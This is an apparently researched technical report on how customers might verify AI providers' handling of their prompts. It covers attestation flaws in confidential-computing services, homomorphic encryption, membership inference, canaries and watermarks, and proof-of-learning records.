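Passing a prompt through several machines can be safe if each machine checks the next one and refuses to forward the prompt when a check fails. On Venice's route, the gateway recorded the result of its check but did not reliably stop after a failure. It also ran a development version of its system software and built part of its code at start-up, so the measurement did not identify exactly what was running. The operator may have been able to add a login key with full control of the gateway, and the attestation would not have shown whether it had. Error logs could contain fragments of failed requests. Bednar still considers this better evidence than a promise not to log, which seems fair, but it provides much less assurance than the term "private inference" suggests.

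Venice's customers send a key with each request so that the service can encrypt its answer to them, but that key is sent outside the encryption. KTibow, a security researcher, reported in November that Venice's server rewrites this part of every request. An insider or intruder at Venice could therefore substitute another key and read the answers, and KTibow maintains that the weakness could expose the rest of the conversation too. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March, twice by Bednar and once by Miller, without noticing the problem.

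### Miller's audit

Outsiders can read these services' code and old attestations without permission. According to Miller, an auditor uses them to look for ways the host could change what runs, or what the program can access, without the change appearing in the attestation.

Almost nobody was checking systematically, and volunteers do most of the checking. Of these volunteers, the reviewers at teemoon came closest to preventing the NEAR AI breach. They noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy separated those functions from the internet. They missed the flaw in the proxy and the function that could run code.

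Miller also runs a public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, which automatically tests about twenty providers each day. In a copy from May 2026, one of Venice's encrypted models passed seven of eight checks, two other models timed out, and a fourth had no attestation available. According to the page, even passing every check doesn't establish that a prompt stays private from end to end.

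Public code and logs made all these discoveries possible. A closed service could have the same flaws without anyone outside knowing. But four reviews missed Venice's key problem, so it is only weak evidence of safety when volunteers find nothing.

### Defences

Patches deal with Mior, Skyfall and bugs like the one in SGLang, provided that customers' software requires the patched versions. WhatsApp's software originally relied on the version number that the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer one. It now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD and rejects any version below a minimum.

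No software update is likely to remove the physical attacks completely. Operators can make it harder to divert a connection to an attacker's own machine by publishing the identities of their approved chips and having clients reject all others. Meta has restricted which processors its service trusts and publishes the identities of authorised hosts in an outside log. A list like this protects against outsiders more than against the operator that maintains it. If a separate company runs the data centre and vouches for the machines, a provider that wanted to tamper with them would need that company's help.

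When a request passes through a chain of machines, the safest rule is for each machine to forward nothing unless the next one passes its attestation check. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (June 2026) promises this and a signed receipt for each request. The November breach, however, went through a server in bypass mode, so a customer's software also has to reject servers running in development modes.

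Source code review is still necessary, but it did not catch the NEAR AI flaw in time. Trail of Bits recommends that developers also test a system with malformed inputs and deliberately misbehaving components. These tests could have caught many of the problems in WhatsApp's service.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip. The customer encrypts the prompt and keeps the only key. The provider runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns an answer that only the customer can decrypt.

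A toy version of an early scheme shows how this can work. The customer's secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the customer picks random whole numbers r and q and computes

c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt, the customer divides c by p and takes the remainder. The decrypted bit is 0 if the remainder is even and 1 if it is odd. With p = 101, one encryption of 1 is 712 (r = 2, q = 7) and another is 508 (r = 1, q = 5). The provider, which doesn't know p, multiplies them and gets 361,696. The customer divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 15, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1.

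The remainders 5 and 3 act as noise that hides the bits, and multiplication makes the noise grow. If the provider multiplies the result by 508 twice more, the noise reaches 15 × 3 × 3 = 135. That is larger than p, so the remainder becomes 34, and the customer wrongly reads 0. Practical schemes use very large numbers and periodically reduce the noise with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. They must also replace some of a language model's functions with approximations built from additions and multiplications.

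Homomorphic encryption is, for now, too slow for everyday use of large models. *THOR* (2024), by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, reports that processing 128 encrypted tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights, took about ten minutes on one GPU. Without encryption, a GPU does the same work in a few milliseconds, which makes the encrypted run very roughly 100,000 times slower. Newer methods are faster, but the models that businesses pay for can be more than a thousand times larger than BERT-base, and they repeat much of the calculation for every word of an answer.

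If computing on encrypted data became efficient enough, a provider could store every encrypted prompt indefinitely without being able to read any of them, and training on them would produce only encrypted weights that the provider couldn't use. The customer would still need separate proof that the provider had run the right model. Misuse monitoring would also become harder, because a safety classifier could run on the encrypted prompt but only the customer could decrypt the result.

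## Can testing a model show that it was trained on your data?

Attestation can't settle what happened to prompts that a customer sent without it. A customer who suspects that the provider trained on those prompts can still examine the finished model for traces, such as an unusually low loss on the law firm's merger agreement. The statistical test for such traces is called membership inference, where a "member" is an item in the training data.

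### A game between a trainer and a tester

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the test as a game. The trainer draws a training set at random from a population of items, trains a model on it, and flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, the trainer picks an item from the training set; otherwise, the trainer draws a fresh item from the same population. The tester receives the item and can query the model and draw other items from the population, but can't see the training set. The tester then guesses how the coin landed, and random guessing wins half the time.

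Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought membership inference to machine learning. They trained imitations of a target model, called "shadow models", on data they knew, to learn how a model's answers differ between items in its training data and other items. Their median accuracy was 94% against small classifiers built by Google's service and 74% against those built by Amazon's, each trained on 10,000 shopping records.

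The simplest test uses only the loss:

guess "member" if loss(x) < τ

Here x is the item and τ is a cutoff that the tester chooses. When Carlini and colleagues tried this test on an image classifier, the test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were in the training data. Easy images, like stock phrases, have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them.

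Average accuracy does not show this failure, so researchers now report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Accusing a provider requires a very low false positive rate, so the useful measure is the true positive rate at that level. When the cutoff was set to flag 0.1% of non-members, the loss test flagged none of the members.

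### Comparing the model with its alternatives

Carlini and colleagues designed a stronger test, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which asks how a model would treat this particular item with and without training on it. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them including x and half without it. For each one, the tester records the probability p that it gives the correct answer for x and converts it to a score, ln(p / (1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve. The tester then has a mean and spread for the models that trained on x (μ_in, σ_in) and for those that didn't (μ_out, σ_out). If the target model's score is s, the test computes

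Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

where N is the height of the bell curve at s. A large Λ points to training.

Suppose reference models that trained on x score 3 on average, the others score 1, and both groups have a spread of 1. A target score of 3 gives Λ = e² ≈ 7.4, so the score is about seven times as likely if the model trained on x. A stock phrase that scores 3 either way gives Λ = 1, which is correctly no evidence of training. A version of the test that needs less compute uses only reference models trained without x and measures how unusual the target's score would be among them.

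At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training examples for the same kind of image classifier. For a small language model trained for 20 passes over its data, it identified 1.4%.

### Large language models

A large language model typically reads most of its training text about once, so each text leaves a fainter trace. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The models never saw a held-out portion of the Pile, so the researchers knew which texts had been used in training. They measured each test's AUC, the probability that it scores a random training text above a random held-out text, which is 0.5 for random guessing. No test exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code, even for the largest model,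 which has 12 billion weights.

One reason is that the models were trained in a single pass over their data. When Duan and colleagues tested models trained on the same data several times, the AUC rose with the number of passes. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise links LiRA's success to the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. Another reason is that unseen text usually overlaps with the training data. In the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles, over 30% of seven-word sequences also appear in the training data.

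Earlier studies had reported much better results, but many of them took members and non-members from different populations, when a valid test needs both to come from the same one. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed this by guessing membership without querying any model. One popular dataset, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published test caught 43.2% of the members, while a simple classifier that used only which words a page contained caught 94.7%. Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight datasets they tried, including some whose creators had taken care to remove such differences.

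*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that a leading test was detecting the age of the text. The paper replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that Pythia had never trained on, and the test still separated this text from the newer pages, with an AUC of 0.7.

### Stronger tests

Results were also poor with LiRA, a more expensive test that hardly anyone can afford to run because it involves training hundreds of language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. With 128 reference models per test and one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

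Their tests detected membership better than chance. Half the texts in the pool were members, and among the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely members, 713 were. The other 287 would have been false accusations, even though the testers knew the training recipe and drew their reference data from the same source. Many individual verdicts could also change with the random seed that set the order of the training data.

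The most informative experiment so far is from October 2026. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its exact order. They made 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. Then they repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training with the chosen documents swapped in. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data apart from the swapped documents.

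For documents that were new to the model and appeared once in training, training raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average, relative to the paired document that was left out. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, so training on a document once does leave a trace. That trace rarely identifies a particular document, because the loss also varies for other reasons. With the twin for comparison, the AUC was 0.767, but the basic test caught only 3.8% of training documents at a false positive rate of 1%. An improved version caught 8.8%. Also setting a separate cutoff for each kind of document raised the figure to 31.4%, though it was still only 12.5% for scientific papers. Tests with no reference model did little better than chance.

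Text is easier to detect when it is repeated in the training data. Papers included eight times were detected about 79% of the time, though that figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Some business text, such as the standing instructions a company sends with every request, repeats far more often and might therefore be easier to detect. A trainer who removes duplicates would take away that advantage.

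Counting copies is much less revealing without a twin for comparison. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up exactly how often sentences from six novels appeared in the training data of two model families. The loss test did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. It worked well only on famous, widely quoted lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. The sentences were 10 to 16 words long and the famous set had only twelve sentences, so this doesn't contradict the results on whole papers, but it suggests that the loss alone can't separate training on a text from the text's general familiarity.

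### Pooling many documents

Weak evidence about single documents can add up, and a company that sends one contract to a model has usually sent hundreds. Maini and colleagues pool this evidence in a test they call dataset inference. The owner provides the suspect texts and a second set from the same source that nobody could have trained on. The tester splits both sets in half and runs many membership tests on the first halves to find which ones distinguish the two sets. The tester then scores the second halves with the most useful tests and checks whether the sets' scores differ by more than chance would explain.

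About 1,000 text sequences were enough to detect that Pythia had been trained on each part of the Pile, at a significance level of 0.1. There were no false alarms when Pythia had trained on neither of the two sets being compared. A significance level of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, since a valid test would wrongly flag up to one in ten innocent providers.

Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer documents. In their matched pairs, the average effect was 0.71 times the spread between pairs. Averaging m pairs shrinks the noise by a factor of √m, so the effect stands 0.71 × √m standard errors above zero. To detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 2.5 standard errors:

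m ≈ (2.5 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.4, so 13 pairs

Fourteen pairs would be enough with a reference model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order. When the reference was an older checkpoint of the same model, the number rose to 87.

These small numbers depend on a fair comparison. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly flagged the papers more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more documents doesn't fix this, because the difference between the sources doesn't average out. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that an accuser could exploit this difference by choosing a skewed comparison set.

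Suitable comparison texts are also hard to find. Few writers set any aside, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that the source of the suspect texts may no longer exist. The work on synthetic data proposes generating imitations of the owner's writing and correcting for the difference between real and generated text. That might help, but the two sides could then dispute the correction too.

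Another obstacle is that most of these tests need the model's loss on a text the tester chooses, which a commercial interface may not report. Maini and colleagues assume that an arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain the loss from the provider.

### What one hit is worth

Suppose the law firm sees a 5% chance that the provider trained on its merger agreement, and has a test that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. The test flags the agreement. The new probability is

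(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.0145 ≈ 34%

Among 1,000 firms in this position, the provider would have trained on the agreements of 50, and the test would flag 5 of those. It would also flag 9 or 10 of the other 950. So after a positive result, the provider is still more likely innocent than guilty, although the firm has good reason to investigate. With the 3.8% detection rate from the basic OLMo test, a positive result would raise the probability that the provider trained on the firm's agreements to only 17%.

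| Chance of training before the test | After a hit | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 91% | 48% |

The table assumes a false positive rate of 1%. If the test instead flags 10% of similar documents that the model was not trained on, a hit is equally likely whether or not the model was trained on this one, so the prior probability of 5% does not change.

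### The false positive rate that nobody can measure

Whether anyone can know that rate for a commercial model is the subject of Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. They treat an accusation as a statistical test of the null hypothesis that the provider trained the model without x. If T is the test's score and S is the range of scores that counts as a hit, then

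false positive rate = probability that T(f, x) falls in S, over models f trained without x

The text x stays fixed here and the model varies. To estimate the rate, a tester would have to train many models the way the provider did, on the provider's data with x removed. The customer doesn't know the provider's data or training method and couldn't afford to train the models.

Testers usually estimate the false positive rate by running the test on the one model they have and counting how often it flags other documents that the provider can't have used. Zhang and colleagues show with an example that this estimate can be very wrong. Suppose that half of all models trained without a text x have a loss of 0 on x, while every other unseen text always has a loss of 1. A tester who flags any loss below 0.5 would find no false positives among the other texts, even though the actual false positive rate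 for x is 50%.

Some researchers try to make the comparison texts as similar to x as possible, for instance by taking articles from just before and just after the date when the provider stopped collecting data. This removes much of the difference in age, but it works only for texts from around that date. The date the provider publishes can also be unreliable, as OpenAI has acknowledged that training sets may include some later material.

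Maini and colleagues suggest using held-out data from the same source for comparison, such as an author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version differs from its drafts in quality and structure, so a model may predict it more easily without having trained on it. Nik Khah's results support this objection. When he changed one word in a sentence from a novel, the models gave the original a higher probability in over 90% of cases, by about the same margin whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times in the training data. The models were apparently responding to the author's choice of words.

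Publication causes a subtler problem, because a model can learn details of a published text from other sources. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because it was trained on reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages about him.

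This objection is weaker for private prompts, since public web pages don't discuss a confidential merger agreement. A business that plans ahead can also create a fair comparison set by finishing a batch of documents, then flipping a coin for each to decide whether to send it to the provider. If the provider trained on none of them, any difference between the model's results on the sent and unsent documents is due to chance, and the false positive rate follows from the coin flips alone. But the business presumably wants help with all its documents, and it can't use this method for prompts it has already sent. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend planting random strings in the data, which relies on the same logic. They also accept evidence from watermarked data or from long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

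The OLMo experiment shows that the argument depends on how much the provider discloses. If a developer publishes its training data and recipe, a tester with enough computing power can train a model without x. Two official OLMo runs with different data orders had nearly the same loss on unseen text, so even a few models trained without x might describe the null hypothesis fairly well. Customers of closed commercial models don't have the data or recipe to train such models.

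### When the model trained on something similar

A test can also flag text that the model never trained on because it resembles text that the model did train on. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests with low overall false positive rates had far higher rates on items that closely resembled training items, in some cases several thousand times the overall rate.

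Rezaei and Liu imagine a court case in which an auditor presents a list of items that the test identified as training data. The accused company presents many similar items that it can't have trained on, shows that the test flags those too, and asks the judge to dismiss the case. They compare this to DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population group.

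Those tests were on image classifiers, but Banaei and colleagues found a related effect in language models. About 90% of the tokens they inserted came from scientific papers. The model also became better at predicting scientific papers they had left out, and this improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra improvement from training on a particular paper. Merger agreements share much standard wording, so testing a model lawfully trained on public agreements could produce a hit on the firm's private one. The provider might then offer its training records as a defence, but outsiders would need a way to check them.

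### Why a clean result shows even less

In the law firm's example, a clean result lowers the probability that the provider trained on the agreement from 5% to 4.6%. The test misses nine in ten texts that were in the training data, so the firm should expect a clean result either way.

The trace of a single document also fades as training continues. Documents used early in the OLMo run had at most about a fifth of their peak effect left by the end. But 89% of the average effect remained after the institute's full recipe for tuning the raw model into an assistant.

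Small changes to the text can also hide training. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in a training text with a random one, the tests almost never flagged the altered version. A provider that strips names and account numbers from prompts before training, as a sensible privacy measure, could unintentionally make the original prompts harder to detect. A deceptive provider could paraphrase everything. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers this case and concludes that existing tests respond mostly to wording and to differences between text collections.

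A negative result from a pooled test is stronger evidence. If the test would detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability that the provider trained on the data from 5% to about 1%. But the test requires matched documents and a close reference model, which a commercial customer won't normally have. The result also applies only to the model tested, and the provider may have used the prompts to train an internal model or one it hasn't released yet.

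## Does marking data in advance give sound evidence of training?

The law firm has no baseline for judging the model's loss on an agreement it has already sent. It can create one for its next document by adding a randomly chosen string before sending it, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

### Ranking one string among 1,000

Suppose the firm generates N = 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and adds it to the agreement as a reference code, which serves as a training canary. The firm keeps the other 999 secret and doesn't use them anywhere. When the provider releases a new model, the firm measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and sorts them from lowest to highest loss.

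If the provider didn't train on the agreement, the model contains no information about which string the firm drew. It may still predict some strings more easily than others, but the planted one is equally likely to be anywhere in the order:

probability that the planted string is among the first k ≤ k/N

The string the firm drew comes first by chance once in 1,000 times and reaches the top ten 1% of the time. These odds hold however the provider trained the model, because only k strings can occupy the first k places. A model may happen to have a very low loss on one string, but this would mislead the firm only if the firm had drawn that string.

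In the earlier example, a test that caught 10% of cases and had a false positive rate of 1% raised the probability of training from 5% to 34%. If the firm counts only a first place among 1,000 as a hit, and still catches 10% of cases, a hit raises it to

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 84%

The firm has to draw the string uniformly at random, and the string must not affect anything else the model trains on. A meaningless code is safer than a catchy invented name, which people might repeat online. The firm could cheat by claiming, after seeing the ranking, that it planted whichever string came first. To rule this out, it can publish a commitment to the list and the drawn string before sending the document. A court would still want evidence that the firm hadn't posted the string on a public website, where the provider could have collected it.

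### Adding up weak results

A single canary often affects the model too weakly to rank first in its list. The firm can plant 20 canaries, each drawn at random from its own list. The draws are independent for any given model, so if the model wasn't trained on the canaries, about two should rank in the top tenth of their lists. The chance of seven or more doing so is then about 0.24%, even though none of the seven would be convincing alone.

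The firm can also average the positions. The AUC, used earlier to compare membership tests, is roughly the average share of unused strings that a planted string beats. Without training that share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.289. To detect training 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate, the firm needs about

m ≈ (2.5 × 0.289 / (AUC − 0.5))²

canaries. That is 9 for an AUC of 0.75, about 210 for 0.55, and about 5,200 for 0.51. If the provider trains on only a tenth of the prompts it keeps, the average effect shrinks tenfold and the firm needs 100 times as many canaries.

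### How many copies leave a trace

The method began as a privacy check that developers could run on their own models. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 weights. Given the first few digits, the model completed the number. In a similar experiment they planted "The random number is 281265017", and it ranked first among all possible endings. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. They measured memorisation as

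exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

With a billion possible nine-digit endings, ranking first gives an exposure of about 30 bits. An exposure of e bits means the probability of ranking that high by chance is 2⁻ᵉ, so exposure is the rank test's result on another scale. Google used the method to limit leaks from Smart Compose, which suggests text in Gmail and was trained on millions of users' emails.

Large models are harder to mark because each canary is a much smaller part of the training data. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights whose training data happened to contain cryptographic hashes that people had pasted into a programming forum. Hashes look like random strings, so the researchers could compare the model's loss on these hashes with its loss on new random strings. Detection became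 reliable at about 90 occurrences. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after appearing 12 times, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 occurrences to give strong results. Longer strings work better because averaging over more tokens reduces the noise.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) got weaker results from a controlled experiment in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted nonsense passages into books used to train a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens. For 100-token passages, the AUC was 0.748 with 1,000 copies in a book, 0.639 with 100 copies, and 0.550 with one copy, even though the model was trained on each book twice. Passages of 25 tokens were hard to detect even with 1,000 copies. Among the 100-token passages with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

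BLOOM is more than 100 times larger than that model and was trained on about a ninth as much text, which probably explains much of the difference. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, separated these effects by training models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with randomly chosen texts inserted up to 256 times. The larger model memorised texts after fewer copies, and the same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger training set. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of a 1-billion-weight model's training, the model had forgotten them by the end.

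*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), found that a few copies near the end of training could leave a stronger trace than many earlier ones. It also found that adding more canaries can greatly increase memorisation. This may help detection, but it makes the result a poor guide to how well the model memorises ordinary prompts.

### Marking the wording

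A long random string looks out of place in a contract. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, hide the mark in the choice of words instead. A language model rewrites each document several times, each time favouring a different secret set of words. The owner releases one version and keeps the others private. Later, the owner compares the suspect model's loss on the released and private versions of each document to check whether it is lower on the released ones.

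Randomising only the wording also lets the law firm send every agreement, instead of withholding half of them as a control group.

Rastogi and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-weight model on 6.7 billion tokens that included reworded questions from four AI tests. Each question appeared once, and each test made up less than 0.001% of the data. STAMP detected all four tests, with p-values of 0.0007 or lower. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model hadn't trained on the text. Ordinary membership inference on the same questions did no better than guessing. About 600 questions were enough for STAMP to reach a p-value near 0.001.

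*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) reports a flaw in STAMP's statistics. On models that had never seen the marked data, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them in up to 15.8% of trials. The owner chooses a handful of word sets only once, so a model may happen to favour the released one across the documents. A safer design draws the released version separately for each document and calculates the p-value from those draws, as in the rank test.

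Huang and colleagues' own method needs only the text a model writes. They secretly pick 250 random pairs of common words and lightly edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. For example, one edit added "people" and "planet" to a question about protecting animal habitats. They then ask the suspect model for thousands of new questions and check whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs. If the model never saw the data, the secret pairs are just a random selection, so the false positive rate is again known.

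In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion weights on 1,000 marked questions, making three passes through the data, and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level. When they mixed in other text so that the marked questions made up 0.7% of the tokens, they still detected the mark in the two larger models but not in the two smaller ones. They did not test the method on a model's main training run.

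| Study | Model size | Marked text | Access | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Sharer* | 600,000 weights | A nine-digit number | Token probabilities | Ranked first among all endings |
| Wei and colleagues, on BLOOM | 176 billion | Hashes, about 90 copies | Token probabilities | Reliable at the 5% level |
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 100 tokens, 1,000 copies per book | Token probabilities | AUC 0.748 |
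| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 100 tokens, one copy per book | Token probabilities | AUC 0.550 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 1 billion | Hundreds of questions, each once | Token probabilities | 4 of 4 datasets |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 to 9 billion | 1,000 questions, three passes | Generated text | 58 of 60 runs |

### When a model recites the text

If a model writes out a long passage of the merger agreement, the firm may not need a planted mark. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another form of rank test, in which the passage has come first among all plausible continuations:

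false positive rate ≈ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If the firm tries 1,000 prompts and gets back a 50-token passage in which each token had two equally plausible alternatives, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, such passages, so the chance of a coincidence across the 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion. Real text is more predictable. A standard clause on governing law may have only a few plausible endings, and the model could have learned it from thousands of public contracts. A match is convincing when it contains names, prices and odd phrasing that appear nowhere else and weren't in the firm's prompt.

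Coincidence is even less likely when a model reproduces a canary. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, includes a 28-character canary so its developers can recognise models exposed to its files. In a trillion characters of random text, the canary would appear about 2 × 10⁻²² times on average. But reproducing it doesn't prove training, because someone may have pasted the files into the prompt. A law firm should therefore test from a new account, with web search, saved memory and file access switched off. Otherwise the model might be reading a stored copy of the agreement, which would be evidence of retention rather than training.

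Models rarely recite text they have seen only a few times. In the *Hubble* experiments, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data, but exact reproduction began to increase only at 16 copies. If a model doesn't recite the agreement, the firm therefore has very little evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

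### Customer prompts are harder than web pages

Most of these experiments put marked text directly into the training data, whereas a customer's prompt would probably pass through several stages of processing first. A privacy filter that removes account numbers may also remove a random code, and deduplication can reduce 1,000 copies to one. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to avoid deduplication, but notes that a developer who knows about traps could remove them.

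During fine-tuning, developers often compute the loss only on the response, so the model reads the prompt without being trained to predict it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* identifies this masking as a control on memorisation. A canary that appears only in a customer's prompt may therefore leave little trace, even if the provider trained on the whole conversation. The customer can ask the model to repeat the canary in its answer, which puts a copy in the text on which the loss would be computed.

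Providers may also rewrite prompts or use them to generate synthetic examples. Huang and colleagues found that their mark usually survived deleted words and swapped synonyms, but they accept that no mark can survive arbitrary rewriting. Facts last better than exact strings, though an invented fact can't be detected if the synthetic examples leave it out. When the *Hubble* researchers trained models on paraphrased biographies, the models could still supply personal details from them, at least when there were many paraphrases of each. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) similarly found that canaries based on a topic withstood paraphrasing best, although they were also the easiest to notice.

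The rank test can still work on an interface that hides token probabilities, because it can use any score, including whether the model picks the right answer from a list. A cruder score makes training harder to detect but doesn't increase the false positive rate.

Customers have one advantage over authors of web pages, because a canary in a company's standing instructions could reach the provider 10,000 times in a week. If the provider trained on those requests without removing duplicates, the training data would contain far more than the 90 or so occurrences that were enough in BLOOM.

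### A test a customer could run today

For an interface that returns only text, the law firm could invent 200 property projects and randomly assign each to one of five cities. It would commit to the list, keep the list off its other systems, and spread the facts over several months of requests from an ordinary business account. Some of the requests should ask the model to restate the city. The firm should keep these requests separate from real client work, since the false facts could otherwise end up in a legal document.

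When a new model comes out, the firm asks it which of the five cities each project is in. If the model was not trained on the data, the firm should expect about 40 correct answers, and the chance of 56 or more is about 0.4%. If training raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 30%, it would answer at least 56 correctly about three times in four. No published experiment shows how much a commercial model's accuracy would rise.

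The firm can get some idea by planting a different set of facts through an account that has agreed to training, an option OpenAI offers its API customers. If the new model knows those facts but not the ones from the ordinary account, the clean result is much more informative. If it knows neither set, the test may be too weak. The firm should also question a model released before the firm invented the projects. That model should get about 40 right, and a much higher score would suggest a mistake in the draw or questions that gave away the answers.

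Where token probabilities are available, the firm can use long random strings instead. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses canaries of at least 60 tokens, far longer than an ordinary reference number.

As with traceable secrets, each route needs its own set of canaries. A positive result shows that the planted text reached the training data, but a router or reseller could have kept it and passed it on. Each new model also needs a fresh set, because the provider can learn from the test questions which projects interest the firm. If the firm tests ten models at a 1% false positive rate, it has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should set a stricter threshold for each test.

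### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the firm initially estimates a 5% chance that the provider trains on its prompts, and the new model gets only 43 cities right. If training would have raised accuracy to 30%, this clean result lowers the probability to about 1.3%. If training would have raised it only to 21%, the test would have detected training about 1% of the time, and the probability stays at almost exactly 5%. The firm can't choose between these figures without evidence of how much the provider's training would have raised accuracy.

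Evidence that marking works for text a model sees only once is scarce and mixed. Meeus and colleagues could barely detect long passages when they tested each one separately, while Rastogi and colleagues detected training on hundreds of reworded questions by testing them together, in a much smaller training run. A customer who plants a dozen codes in a dozen prompts and finds no trace of them has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the provider trained on those prompts.

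Marking data doesn't help the firm test an internal model that it can't query, or a classifier that returns no text to customers. The provider could train an internal model on the firm's prompts and use that model to write training examples for a public one. The public model might then benefit from the firm's prompts without learning about any of the 200 invented projects.

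## Can a provider prove from its training records that your data was not used?

The customer's tests can only infer a model's training data from the finished model, while the provider can record the data as it trains. If the law firm's planted strings rank suspiciously high in a new model, an honest provider would want to use that record to clear itself. The record only helps if a provider that did train on the firm's prompts couldn't produce an equally convincing one.

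### Re-running parts of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they trained it. During training, the owner saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data items each step used, hashes of those items, and the training settings. A verifier can then load one checkpoint, repeat the next k steps with the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint.

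The two never match perfectly, because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run. The verifier therefore accepts a segment (the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints) if

distance(recomputed weights, recorded weights) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance set in advance. To save work, Jia and colleagues re-run only the segments in which the weights changed most, since a fabricated record tends to contain sudden jumps.

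Checkpoints need a lot of storage. A model with a billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 1,000 segments and fills about 4 terabytes.

Developers often start training from the weights of an earlier model, so the record also has to cover that model. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for it because a thief could otherwise train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim it as their own. The law firm's concern is that the earlier model may already have been trained on the firm's prompts.

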